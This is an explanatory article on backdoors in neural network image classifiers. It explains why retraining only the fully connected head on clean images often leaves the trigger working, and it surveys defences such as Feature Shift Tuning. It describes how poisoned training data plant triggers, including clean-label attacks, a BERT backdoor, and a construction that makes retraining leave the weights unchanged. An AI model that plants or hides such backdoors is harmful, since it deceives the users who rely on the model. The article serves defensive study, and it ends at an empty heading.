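# Why retraining only the fully connected layers often fails to remove a backdoor, and where backdoors sit in a network

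## Backdoors, convolutional kernels and classifier heads

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored image classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly, so a buyer who tests it on them finds nothing wrong, but when the trigger appears it gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. This is a practical risk because many organisations download trained models or rely on training data that they cannot inspect in full. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, concluded that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the network's normal performance is still an unsolved problem.

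Retraining only the last part of a network, its fully connected layers, on clean images takes little compute, but the trigger often still works afterwards. This suggests that the backdoor is in the earlier, convolutional layers, though how far that inference holds depends on what the two parts of the network do and on what it means for a backdoor to be "in" a layer.

### From image to class scores

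A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of numbers. A kernel, or filter, is a small block of weights that the network slides over the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The resulting map, called a channel, has high values where the local pattern matches the kernel and low values elsewhere. Each value is called an activation. A layer has many kernels and so produces many channels. The next layer's kernels slide over all of these channels at once, so they respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Between layers, a non-linear function typically sets negative values to zero, and a pooling step may shrink each map by merging neighbouring values.

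*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2019), an early study of backdoors, used a digit classifier small enough to follow by hand. It takes a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. The first layer has sixteen kernels of 5 by 5 weights and produces sixteen channels of 24 by 24 activations, because a kernel five pixels wide fits into 24 positions along a row of 28. Pooling reduces each channel to 12 by 12. The second layer has 32 kernels, each spanning all sixteen channels, and produces 32 channels of 8 by 8, which pooling reduces to 4 by 4. This gives 32 × 4 × 4 = 512 numbers. Two fully connected layers follow, in which every output depends on every input. The first turns the 512 numbers into another 512, and the second turns those into ten scores, one for each digit. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the classifier predicts the digit with the highest probability.

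Everything before the fully connected layers is the trunk, or feature extractor. The fully connected layers are the head. If x is the image and φ(x) the list of features that the trunk computes from it, a head with a single layer works as follows:

scores = W φ(x) + b

W is a table of weights with one row per class and one column per feature, and b holds one constant per class. To score a class, the head multiplies each feature by that class's weight for it, sums the products and adds the constant. A head with several layers has no single W, but its last layer has the same form, with φ(x) standing for the output of the previous layer.

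A network can be split after any layer, not only between the trunk and the head. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) writes a split after layer ℓ as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h covers all layers up to and including ℓ and g covers the rest. Subtracting h(x) for a clean image from h(x) for the same image with a trigger gives the trigger's displacement at that layer, which is how far and in what direction the trigger moves the network's internal representation.

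### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants a street-sign classifier to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever a small yellow square is stuck to it. The attacker pastes a yellow square onto some photographs of stop signs, labels them "speed limit" and adds them to the training set. Training then adjusts the weights as usual to reduce the error on all the examples together, most of which are correctly labelled. To fit the altered pictures as well, the network has to treat a yellow square on a stop sign as evidence for "speed limit" that outweighs the red octagon. The backdoor is stored in the weights, and the architecture stays as the user specified it. Gu and colleagues planted this backdoor, and their network misclassified a real stop sign near their office when they put a yellow Post-it note on it.

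Three quantities describe such an attack, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give the usual formulas:

- The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned training examples divided by the size of the training set. In a set of 50,000 images, a rate of 1% means 500 poisoned ones.
- Clean accuracy is the probability that the network classifies an untriggered test image correctly, Pr[f(x) = y], where y is the true label.
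- The attack success rate (ASR) is the probability that the network assigns a triggered image to the attacker's target class, Pr[f(T(x)) = t], where T adds the trigger and t is the target class.

If the test images include members of the target class, even a network without a backdoor scores about 10% on the last formula when there are ten equally common classes, so many experimenters leave those images out. Some attackers have no target class and want only a wrong answer. Experimenters usually measure those attacks by how far accuracy falls on triggered images.

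Besides patches, the triggers Abbasi and colleagues list include faint patterns blended into the whole picture, natural attributes such as a pair of glasses, and slight geometric warps. In "clean-label" attacks, the poisoned images keep plausible labels, so a person checking the data sees nothing wrong. The TrojAI test team used colour filters over the entire image, and triggers that worked only on one class of sign. According to Reese and colleagues, the team created the second kind by pasting the same coloured polygon onto other signs and leaving their labels correct. The network then had to learn the combination of polygon and sign. This complicates any search for the backdoor, since a kernel that responds only to the polygon cannot explain the behaviour on its own.

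### Four ways to retrain

A defender usually does not know the trigger and has only a modest set of clean, correctly labelled images. The defender can use these images to retrain different parts of the network. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) reserved 2% of the training data (1,000 of 50,000 images) for this purpose on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes.

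| Option | Trunk | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Head only, from its old weights | stays frozen | trains from the weights it has |
| Head only, from random weights | stays frozen | starts afresh and trains |
| Trunk only | trains | stays frozen, either as it was or after a random reset |
| Everything (fine-tuning) | trains | trains, from old or random weights |

When the head is a single layer, the first two options are both forms of linear probing. The name fits less well when the head has several linear layers, as in VGG19-BN, one of the networks that Min and colleagues tested. In that network, retraining "the last layer" and retraining "the head" are different experiments. Retraining has to start from random weights when the new task has different classes, as in transfer learning, where a developer adapts an existing network to a new task. *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature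 Extractor* (2019) cites an official TensorFlow tutorial that teaches developers to keep the convolutional layers of a network trained on a large dataset and retrain the fully connected layers on a smaller one.

Min and colleagues tried training the trunk under the old head, kept frozen, and found that the features changed too little, possibly because the compromised head kept them from changing. They therefore gave the head random weights, froze it, and trained the trunk to adapt to it. A method in the TrojAI programme also trains the trunk under a frozen replacement head, but uses one whose class vectors form a highly symmetric arrangement. Researchers have disagreed about whether ordinary fine-tuning is enough. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) argues, against earlier work, that carefully designed fine-tuning removes backdoors with limited loss of performance.

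Even so, a defender has good reasons to start with the head, which is often tiny. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes a CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, with 11,173,962 parameters. Its head turns 512 features into ten scores, so it has 512 × 10 + 10 = 5,130 parameters, less than 0.05% of the total. Training so few parameters takes little data and computing time, and it leaves unchanged the features that took extensive training to learn.

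The head's share of the parameters varies widely, however. *Fix your classifier* (2018) reports that the final layer holds 0.07% of all parameters in a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, 8% in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has far more classes, and 53% in the compact ShuffleNet. In the small digit classifier from *BadNets*, the two fully connected layers hold about 95% of the weights. "Retraining the head" therefore changes nearly all of that network but almost none of a ResNet-18.

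Evidence from a related problem is also encouraging. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as a water background when recognising waterbirds. One network, trained on pictures in which background and bird type agreed 95% of the time, reached only 73.8% accuracy on its worst group of test images. When the same kind of birds appeared against plain grey, its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%. The trunk had learned to recognise the birds well, but the head gave too much weight to the background. Retraining the last layer, which amounts to logistic regression, corrected much of this, and on large ImageNet models it took minutes on a single graphics processor.

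A trigger resembles a misleading cue that somebody planted on purpose, but retraining the head is less promising against a backdoor than against a misleading background. The retraining set that Kirichenko and colleagues used included birds on the "wrong" backgrounds, from which the new head could learn that the background was unreliable. A defender's clean images contain no triggers, so the head can't learn from them that the trigger is unreliable.

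### Three meanings of "where the backdoor sits"

In a made-up network, three features measure how strongly an image shows a red octagon, digits, and a yellow square. A clean stop sign gives φ(x) = (5, 0, 0), and adding the sticker changes this to (5, 0, 4). In the head, the weights are (1, 0, 0) for "stop" and (0, 1, 2) for "speed limit", and the constants are zero. The clean sign therefore scores 5 for "stop" and 0 for "speed limit". With the sticker, it scores 5 and 8, so the backdoor makes the network classify it as a speed limit sign.

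In this network, the trunk layers whose kernels raise the third feature from 0 to 4 detect the trigger. The head links that detection to the target class through the weight of 2. A defender could remove the behaviour by changing either the head or the trunk. In the head, setting the weight to zero is enough, as is lowering it to 1, which leaves "speed limit" with 4 points against 5. Silencing the third feature in the trunk also works, even if the head is unchanged.

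In another version of the example, the kernels respond to a yellow square as if it were digits, so the sticker produces (5, 8, 0). The scores are again 5 and 8, but the head now uses a weight that is necessary for recognizing genuine speed-limit signs, and the association between trigger and target class is now in the convolutional layers.

Attackers have built networks close to both versions. In *BackWeak* (2025), the attacker freezes the classification layer and trains only the trunk, so the trigger must reach the target class through an unaltered head. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoored network that differs from its clean counterpart only in the weights of the output layer, so its trunk responds to the trigger exactly as a clean trunk would. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes an attack between the two, TrojanNN, which selects influential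 neurons at an intermediate depth, freezes every layer before them and retrains the rest. Where a backdoor sits therefore depends partly on the attack, so a finding about one kind of backdoor may not apply to others.

The answer to the third question does not settle the first or second. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) demonstrates this in a language model with 1,024 attention heads (components that have nothing to do with a classifier's head). An earlier method had picked out 16 of them as the place where the model represents truthfulness. The best possible edit at those 16 made the model about as truthful as an edit without that restriction. This does not show that the method had found the right place, because the same procedure often worked just as well on 16 heads chosen at random. Of 24 heads tested one at a time, five were each enough on their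 own. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports similarly that where causal tracing located a fact in a language model did not predict where editing would succeed. Neither study concerns image backdoors, and both changed a model's behaviour without removing a planted one. Their numbers therefore do not carry over to backdoors, but the logical gap between where an edit works and where a behaviour is located does, as the three-feature network shows.

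Each type of experiment on backdoors therefore supports a different, limited conclusion. Measuring activations can show that a layer responds to the trigger, but later layers may not use that response. If disabling a channel makes the ASR collapse, that change was sufficient to suppress the backdoor, but other changes might have worked just as well. Even if retraining the head lowers the ASR, the trunk may still respond to the trigger as strongly as before.

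If retraining the head fails, that shows only that this training run, on these images, did not produce a head that ignores the trigger. Such a head may still exist. In the first version of the toy network, replacing the 2 with a 0 gives one. Whether training finds it depends on whether any of the clean images activates the third feature.

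## Why a head retrained on clean images can keep responding to the trigger

Training on a clean image can change a weight in the head only if the feature that weight multiplies is active on that image. If clean images never activate the trigger feature, the weights on that feature stay the same, and the head keeps classifying triggered images as the target class. The argument below is derived from the training loss, not from experiments, and assumes a frozen trunk, a single-layer head, and plain gradient descent on clean, correctly labelled images.

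### Derivation: which weights clean images can change

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y for an image of true class y, where p_y is the probability that the softmax function gives to that class. Let w_c be the row of head weights for class c. Differentiating the loss with respect to w_c and adding up over the clean images gives

gradient for w_c = Σ (p_c − 1[y = c]) φ(x)

The term 1[y = c] is 1 if the image belongs to class c and 0 otherwise, so the bracketed expression is the error in the predicted probability. At each step, gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from w_c.

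Each term in the gradient of a head weight is an error multiplied by an activation. If the trigger channel is zero on all clean images, the gradient of its weights is zero for every class, however large the errors are.

The same holds for combinations of channels. Each update is a weighted sum of clean feature vectors, so training cannot change the head along any direction perpendicular to all of them. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) derives the matching result for the trunk of a simple linear model, where fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged in directions perpendicular to the training data. Using more clean images can therefore let training change the head in more directions. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so retraining on 50 clean images can change the head in at most 50 directions, while 1,000 images may cover all 512.

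An approximate version of this holds for networks in general. According to *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), the effect of one small fine-tuning step on the backdoor depends on the inner product of the loss gradient on triggered examples and the loss gradient on clean ones. If the two gradients are perpendicular, the step leaves the backdoor unchanged, to a first approximation.

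The error can also be the factor close to zero, because a backdoored network already classifies clean images well. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned all layers of a backdoored CIFAR-10 network for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on 5% of the clean training images. The trigger was a picture blended into the whole image. The ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. The gradients were tiny for all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, and about as small for ordinary neurons as for those most involved in the backdoor. Silent trigger channels can't fully explain this, since they would have made only the backdoor neurons' gradients small.

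More clean data may not help much either. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that fine-tuning on all the available clean images lowered the clean loss but kept the weights in a region where the backdoor still works. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) trains on random wrong labels to make the errors large, and proves that this causes the most forgetting a given set of clean images can produce. With a frozen trunk, however, even wrong labels would not change the head's weights for a channel that is exactly zero on those images.

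### Two cases with numbers

For example, suppose the trunk of a dog-and-cat classifier has three channels (dog, cat, trigger). A clean dog image gives (4, 0, 0) and a clean cat image gives (0, 4, 0). The attacker's target class is "cat".

The trigger has a **dedicated channel**, as in the first version of the stop-sign example, so a dog image with the trigger has features (4, 0, 10). The head's weights are (1, 0, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1, 1) for "cat". A clean dog image scores 4 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". Adding the trigger raises the "cat" score to 10 and leaves the "dog" score at 4.

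We now retrain this head on one clean dog and one clean cat, with a learning rate of 0.5. The network already assigns each image a probability of 98.2% for the right class, so the errors are only 0.018. After one step, the dog weights are (1.036, −0.036, 0) and the cat weights are (−0.036, 1.036, 1). The trigger weight is still exactly 1, and the triggered dog scores 4.14 for "dog" and 9.86 for "cat".

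The other weights keep growing and eventually outweigh the trigger. This happens once a clean dog's score for "dog" leads its score for "cat" by more than 10 points, which takes about 1,400 steps. If the trigger activated its channel at 20 instead of 10, it would take about 30 million steps, because the errors shrink exponentially as the lead grows.

This slowness is a general property of such training. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that when a linear classifier's training examples can be separated perfectly, its weights approach ŵ log t from any starting point, where t is the number of steps and ŵ is the separator with the widest margin between the classes. That separator is a combination of clean examples, so it gives no weight to a trigger channel that is inactive on clean images. In theory, the old trigger weight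 therefore becomes negligible relative to the others. But the loss falls roughly as 1/t, while the distance to the final direction shrinks only as 1/log t, so a defender who stops when the clean loss is close to zero will usually stop far too early.

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) explain that if clean data leave some directions of the feature space unused, a linear classifier can use them as a dedicated channel for a backdoor and still classify clean examples exactly as before. With enough unused directions, a randomly chosen trigger works even if the attacker doesn't know what the clean data look like.

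The trigger can activate a channel that the target class needs, as in the second version of the stop-sign example. Here it activates the cat channel, and a triggered dog gives (4, 9, 0). The old head scores it 4 for "dog" and 9 for "cat". Retraining on clean images does not correct this. A head that compares only the two animal channels classifies the triggered dog as a cat whenever its weight on the cat channel is more than 4/9 of its weight on the dog channel.

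A head could avoid the error by ignoring the cat channel, using the dog channel as the score for "dog", and giving "cat" a constant score of 2. It would classify both the clean images and the triggered dog correctly. Gradient descent from zero weights does not produce this head because the clean images are symmetrical, so both channels end up with equal weight. Such a head is also less practical with ten classes, since only one class can be recognised by the absence of all the others.

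### Starting again from random weights

Resetting the head removes the old trigger weight, but the effect differs between the two cases. In the shared case, the new head learns from clean cats to use the cat channel, so it classifies the triggered dog as a cat again. In the dedicated case, the trigger weights are now random numbers that clean training never changes, so the trigger pushes the scores toward whichever class has the largest weight, which would be "cat" only by chance.

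That push may be too weak to change the prediction. A common default is to start a layer with 512 inputs at random weights between −0.044 and 0.044. An activation of 10 then shifts the difference between two class scores by at most 0.9, while the correct class leads by 4 or more. A new head that starts from zero weights does not respond to the trigger at all.

| Retraining the head on clean images | Dedicated channel | Shared channel |
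|---|---|---|
| From old weights | Trigger still gives the target class, unless training is very long | Trigger still gives the target class |
| From random weights | Push toward an arbitrary class, often too weak to change the answer | Trigger still gives the target class |

A formula in Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, covers both cases and those in between. They study two classes of normally distributed data and a classifier fitted by least squares. When the classifier trains on clean data alone, the probability that a triggered example goes to the target class is

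ASR = Φ(−S − Aρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. S measures how well separated the classes are, and A is the size of the trigger's displacement, both in units of the noise. ρ is the cosine of the angle between the trigger and the direction from the target class to the other class, so it is zero when the two are perpendicular and negative when the trigger points toward the target.

With S = 2 and A = 6, a perpendicular trigger (ρ = 0) succeeds 2.3% of the time, which is the ordinary error rate. At ρ = −0.5, it succeeds 84% of the time. A trigger therefore needs only a partial overlap with the target's own features to keep working after the head is retrained. The formula does not depend on the head's starting weights, because the noise reaches every direction and least squares has a single solution. The percentages are only illustrative, because the formula assumes that the head has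 fully converged and that features are normally distributed, which real features are not.

Experiments on language models provide some evidence that the trigger can send inputs to an arbitrary class after retraining. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in BERT, a language model, that made it classify film reviews containing the word "Trump" as negative. They then froze the trunk and trained a new head to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. The new classifier put 99.88% of entries containing the trigger under "Animal", a class nobody had chosen, compared with 6.09% of clean entries. A leftover random weight is unlikely to have such a strong effect, so the trigger more probably activated features that the new head had learned to use for animals. The class was less arbitrary in another task, judging whether sentences are grammatical. Most triggered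 sentences were classified as "unacceptable" when the backdoor's original target was "negative", and as "acceptable" when it was "positive".

An experimenter who measures only the ASR could miss a redirected trigger. If the network now classifies dog images with the trigger as frogs, the ASR for "cat" is close to zero and the backdoor appears to be gone, but the images are still misclassified. Measuring accuracy on triggered images would reveal the problem.

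### What each test shows about location

If a defender retrains the head from its old weights and the ASR stays at 100%, this does not prove that the trunk carries the backdoor, because we would expect the same result in both cases. In the dedicated case, the decisive weight is in the head, but nothing in the clean images caused training to change it.

An attacker who supplies the finished network can guarantee that retraining fails. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that any network can be rewritten as one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss. Gradient descent then leaves the weights unchanged, wherever the backdoor is.

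*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) also trains only the last layer, but with an optimiser that rescales each step according to the local shape of the loss. Min and colleagues compared it with ordinary retraining of the last layer on a CIFAR-10 network with a patch trigger and a poisoning rate of 1%. Ordinary retraining left the ASR at 100%. The natural-gradient method reduced it to 6.69%, with clean accuracy of 90.91% instead of 94.02%. The same trunk could therefore support a head that rarely responded to the trigger, though with somewhat lower accuracy, and ordinary retraining had not produced one.

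Survival under a new head is much stronger evidence. If the defender replaces the whole head with one trained from random weights on clean data, and triggered images still go to the attacker's target, then the link between trigger and target cannot have come from the old head. The trunk and ordinary clean training are enough to produce the backdoor, although the old head may have strengthened the effect.

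Two checks would make the test more convincing. The first is to train a new head on a clean trunk and test it on the same trigger, since some triggers also fool clean classifiers, which Seddik and Seddik do not count as a backdoor. The second is to repeat the training from several random starts. If the model predicts the target class every time, the trunk determines the outcome. A prediction that changes between runs suggests that leftover random weights are responsible.

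If replacing the head removes the backdoor, the old head was needed to connect the trigger to the target class, though the trunk may still respond to the trigger.

Few experiments isolate the effect of the reset. *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (2023), which concerns models trained jointly by many users, reset the linear classifier and retrained it on each user's own data for ten epochs. This made the models much more robust, but did not remove the risk completely. The paper compared this method with fine-tuning the whole model from its old weights, so both the starting point and the set of trained layers differed. Min and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by fine-tuning entire networks with either the old head or a randomly reset one. Over eight attacks with low poisoning rates, the average ASR was 74.36% with the old head and 52.60% with the reset one. The reset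 helped but left much of the effect in place, which fits the argument above but does not test it directly, because the trunk was also being trained.

### What weakens the argument

Exact zeros are probably rare. In a ResNet-18, each feature that enters the head is the average of a channel over all positions, after negative values have been set to zero, so it is zero only if the channel is zero everywhere in the image. An attacker can deliberately bring features close to zero on clean images. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Trojans Analysis and Mitigation from the Input Domain*, trained a ResNet-18 with a method that confines the backdoor to chosen neurons, and those neurons became active when the trigger was present but not on clean images. With ordinary poisoned training, the neurons that respond to the trigger may also be active on clean images.

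If clean images activate the trigger channel only weakly, the head has little to learn from. Suppose clean dogs activate the channel at 0.1. In the example, for every 4 points that retraining adds to a clean dog's lead through the dog channel, the trigger's contribution to "cat" falls by only 0.25. If clean cats activate the trigger channel just as much, the two effects cancel and the trigger weight does not change. Optimisers that enlarge the steps for weights with small gradients, such as Adam, can change the trigger weight much more when the activation is weak. This may partly explain the natural-gradient result, although the paper attributes the method's success to a smoother loss surface.

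Weight decay is a more serious objection, because it shrinks every weight a little at each step, even those with no gradient. With a typical decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.5, a trigger weight with no gradient halves in about 2,800 steps, or roughly 350 epochs of 1,000 images in batches of 128. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, can cut this to about 35 epochs at its usual setting of 0.9. At a learning rate of 0.01, halving takes fifty times as long. In the dedicated example, less than two halvings would defeat the trigger, so whether retraining fails can depend on settings unrelated to where the backdoor sits. Weight decay doesn't help in the shared case, because training on clean cat images keeps restoring the weight.

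A larger constant learning rate also shortens the time the clean weights take to outgrow the trigger, but only in proportion to the increase. Raising the rate from 0.3 to 0.7, the range that Min and colleagues tried for the head, cuts the number of steps by a little over half. Increasing the rate as the errors shrink works better. For linear models with an exponential loss, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that such a schedule can speed up convergence to the widest margin from 1/log t to (log t)/√t.

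Heads with several layers complicate both the derivation and the test. The weights from a silent channel into the first layer of the head still get no gradient. But suppose that this layer has one unit for the dog channel and another that adds the cat and trigger channels together. A triggered dog, (4, 0, 10), then gives (4, 10), so the trigger activates the same unit as real cats. The backdoor will survive if a defender replaces only the last layer, even though the trunk has a dedicated trigger channel and the link to "cat" is inside the head. So when a backdoor survives a new last layer, the part responsible could be anywhere before that layer, including the rest of the head.

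Min and colleagues ran into a practical version of this problem with VGG19-BN. Their defence trains the whole network while pushing the classifier's weights away from their old values. It failed when they pushed only the last layer's weights, and worked much better when they pushed the weights of every layer in the head.

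## Retraining experiments on the original task

Min and colleagues compared several ways of retraining the same backdoored networks on the same clean images. Networks with a retrained last layer rarely responded to the trigger if the attacker had poisoned 10% or more of the training set, but they responded as often as before if the attacker had poisoned 1% or less.

### The main comparison

The networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, the defender had 1,000 clean images, and the target class was always "airplane". The four attacks used different triggers:

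- BadNet puts a small checkerboard patch in the lower right corner.
- Blended mixes a Hello Kitty picture into the whole image at 20% strength.
- SSBA adds an invisible pattern that differs from image to image.
- Label-consistent (LC) is a clean-label attack that alters only pictures of airplanes. It adds a patch, and noise that makes the airplane harder to recognise, so the network learns to rely on the patch.

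Min and colleagues tried poisoning rates of 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.5%. The highest rate for LC was 10%, because it poisons only airplane images, which make up a tenth of the data. The researchers compared methods mainly at settings that kept clean accuracy near 92%.

At poisoning rates of 10% or more, retraining the last layer brought the ASR below 5% for every attack and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. It did better on both measures than fine-tuning the whole network. At a 5% poisoning rate, it worked against LC but failed against BadNet, Blended and SSBA, and at 1% and 0.5% it failed against all four. The pattern was similar for two larger convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and for a ResNet-18 on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

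These are the averages over the four attacks at 1% and 0.5%:

| What the defender retrained | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.68% | 89.94% |
| Last layer only | 94.35% | 90.91% |
| Everything, from the old weights | 92.61% | 74.36% |
| Everything, with a fresh random head | 93.64% | 52.60% |
| Trunk only, under a frozen random head | 91.81% | 15.11% |

Retraining the last layer left the attack success rate slightly higher than doing nothing. Retraining the trunk under a random head lowered it most, but also reduced clean accuracy by about 3 points.

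Results varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. With a fresh head and full training, the BadNet trigger still worked on 16.72% of images at a poisoning rate of 1%, but on 79.32% at 0.5%. LC at 1% resisted every method in the table, and even retraining the trunk left its ASR at 64.97%.

Retraining the trunk was also much less reliable on GTSRB. The average ASR afterward was still 43.87% over sixteen attack settings, and 96.10% for Blended at 5%. The ASR there rose as training on clean images continued, which Min and colleagues interpret as the network gradually recovering its old backdoor features. Starting with a random head therefore does not guarantee that the trunk will move away from the backdoor.

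### Entangled features

Min and colleagues attribute the effect of the poisoning rate to where triggered images lie in the trunk's feature space. They argue that at high rates, triggered images form their own group, so a retrained last layer can separate them from real airplanes. At low rates, their features are entangled (mixed up) with those of real airplanes, so adjusting the last layer doesn't easily separate them.

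The evidence is a set of t-SNE plots, which show each image's 512 features as a single point in two dimensions and are designed to keep similar images close together. For the Blended attack at 10%, the triggered images formed a cluster apart from the airplanes. At 1%, they lay among the airplanes and stayed there after full fine-tuning with either the old head or a fresh one. Retraining the trunk under a frozen random head moved them away, and the ASR fell to 8.50%.

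The plots cover one attack at two poisoning rates, and t-SNE can distort distances between groups. The retraining results support the explanation more strongly, since the method that visibly moved the triggered images also worked best. But that method changed the whole trunk and the head at once, so the results don't establish that separating the features removed the backdoor.

Min and colleagues do not explain why a higher poisoning rate should separate the features. One possible reason is that triggered images make up more of the target class, so the network may develop features specifically for them. At 10%, BadNet, Blended and SSBA add about 5,000 triggered images to roughly 5,000 real airplanes, so half of the images labelled "airplane" carry the trigger. At 1%, about one in eleven do.

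The different threshold for LC fits this idea. LC changes no labels and alters only airplane images, so a poisoning rate of 5% already puts the trigger on half of the class. For all four attacks, retraining the last layer worked once about half of the target class carried the trigger. Min and colleagues tested too few rates to establish this as a rule.

The entanglement account seems to conflict with the gradient argument, which implies that a trigger with its own features should be hard to remove because clean images do not activate them. But triggered images can form a separate cluster on a map even if clean images also activate those features, or if the target class scores only slightly higher than the others.

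The dog-and-cat example shows how much the margin matters. The triggered dog had features (4, 0, 10), and retraining took about 1,400 steps to correct the answer. If the features are instead (3, 0, 4), the old head scores the image 3 for "dog" and 4 for "cat", and the same retraining corrects it in about nine steps, even though clean images still never activate the trigger channel. Separated features can therefore be easy or hard to correct, depending on how strongly the triggered image activates the trigger channel and the original object's features.

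### Feature Shift Tuning

Retraining the trunk under a random head costs accuracy because the head never learns anything about the classes. Min and colleagues therefore developed Feature Shift Tuning (FST), which trains the trunk and the head together but keeps the head from returning to its old weights. It starts from a random head and minimises

clean loss + α⟨w, w_old⟩, with the length of w fixed

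Here w is the vector of all the head's weights, w_old is the same vector in the backdoored network, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The term in angle brackets is the inner product, which is the sum of each new weight times the corresponding old one. FST rescales the head after every step to keep the length of w equal to that of w_old, so the penalty depends only on the angle between the new head and the old one. Without this constraint, training could make the penalty arbitrarily negative by enlarging the weights.

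The penalty acts on the head in order to change the trunk. When the head's weights point in a different direction, the trunk has to rearrange its features for the network to classify clean images correctly. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the backdoor features directly, so Min and colleagues use the old head's weights as a stand-in for them.

On CIFAR-10, with α = 0.2 and ten epochs of training, FST reduced the average ASR over nineteen attack settings from 87.81% to 0.52%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.06% to 93.07%. On GTSRB, where retraining the trunk alone had done badly, FST reduced the ASR to 0.41%. With as few as 50 clean images, it still brought the overall ASR on CIFAR-10 below 2%. Against an attack that deliberately blurs the separation between clean and triggered features, FST reduced the ASR from 83.03% to 1.37%.

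Min and colleagues also tested a Swin Transformer, a larger image network built mainly from attention layers instead of convolutions. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, FST reduced the ASR to 0.19%. Full training with a fresh head and no penalty did nearly as well, reducing it to 1.90%. Both methods lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points, FST by slightly more.

That network had already learned its features from ImageNet and then trained on the poisoned data for only ten epochs at a low learning rate, so the backdoor may have changed its trunk less than in a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned images from the start. Because the architecture, dataset and pre-training all differed at once, the experiment does not show which of them made the fresh head so effective.

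Later work confirms that FST lowers the ASR but suggests that it does not fully remove the backdoor. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested how easily the backdoor returns by taking networks that defences had apparently cleaned and training them for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. Networks treated with FST regained an ASR of about 85% on average. A clean network trained on the same images did not learn the backdoor, so the treated networks must have kept something from the original attack.

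The attack success rate (ASR) stayed low in networks fine-tuned on triggered images with correct labels. Real defenders usually cannot fine-tune a network this way because they don't know the trigger, but the result shows that much more thorough removal is possible.

In the same study, Min and colleagues also reactivated the backdoor without changing the treated networks' weights. They trained a second network to produce small image perturbations that imitate the effect of the extra training, then added these to triggered images. An early version of the perturbations also made clean networks misclassify images, so the researchers added a penalty to suppress that effect. Both experiments show that traces of the backdoor remain, but not in which layers, because neither separates the trunk from the head.

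### A fresh head on an unchanged trunk

The main comparison does not include training a new last layer from scratch on the unchanged trunk. The 2023 paper describes a random reset for each method that uses one but mentions none for linear probing, which implies that linear probing started from the old last-layer weights. Its failure at low poisoning rates could therefore come from the trunk, from a link between the trigger and the target class that clean training did not erase from the last layer, or from both.

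Results for the natural-gradient method, which also trains only the last layer, suggest that the old head matters. Averaged over the eight settings in the table, Min and colleagues' figures give an ASR of 19.5%, compared with 90.91% for ordinary retraining. Clean accuracy averages 91.2%, and the overall result is close to that of retraining the trunk. For BadNet, Blended and SSBA, the retrained head rarely assigned triggered images to the target class even though the trunk was unchanged. For LC, it still assigned more than half of them to that class.

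These figures weaken the claim that, at low poisoning rates, entanglement prevents the last layer from separating triggered images from airplanes. The two groups may lie close together on a two-dimensional map but still be separable in 512 dimensions.

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, trained fresh heads on frozen trunks. Their CIFAR-10 network was a WideResNet with thirteen convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and the poisoning rate was 10%. They froze the first eleven convolutional layers. Their "head" included the last two convolutional layers as well as the fully connected layer, and they gave all three random weights and retrained them on 2,500 clean images.

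In an ordinarily trained network, replacing these three layers often failed to remove the backdoor. The attack success rate afterwards was 99.99% for an invisible additive trigger, 51.87% for a watermark, 45.81% for a label-consistent attack and 26.96% for SIG, which overlays a smooth signal on the image. Since the original three layers were gone, the frozen layers and clean training were together enough to reproduce much of the backdoor.

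The result also shows that a high poisoning rate does not ensure success. In a plot of the features for the invisible trigger, triggered automobiles lay among clean airplanes, the target class, even at a 10% poisoning rate. So entanglement depends on more than the share of poisoned images.

### Training the backdoor into a replaceable part

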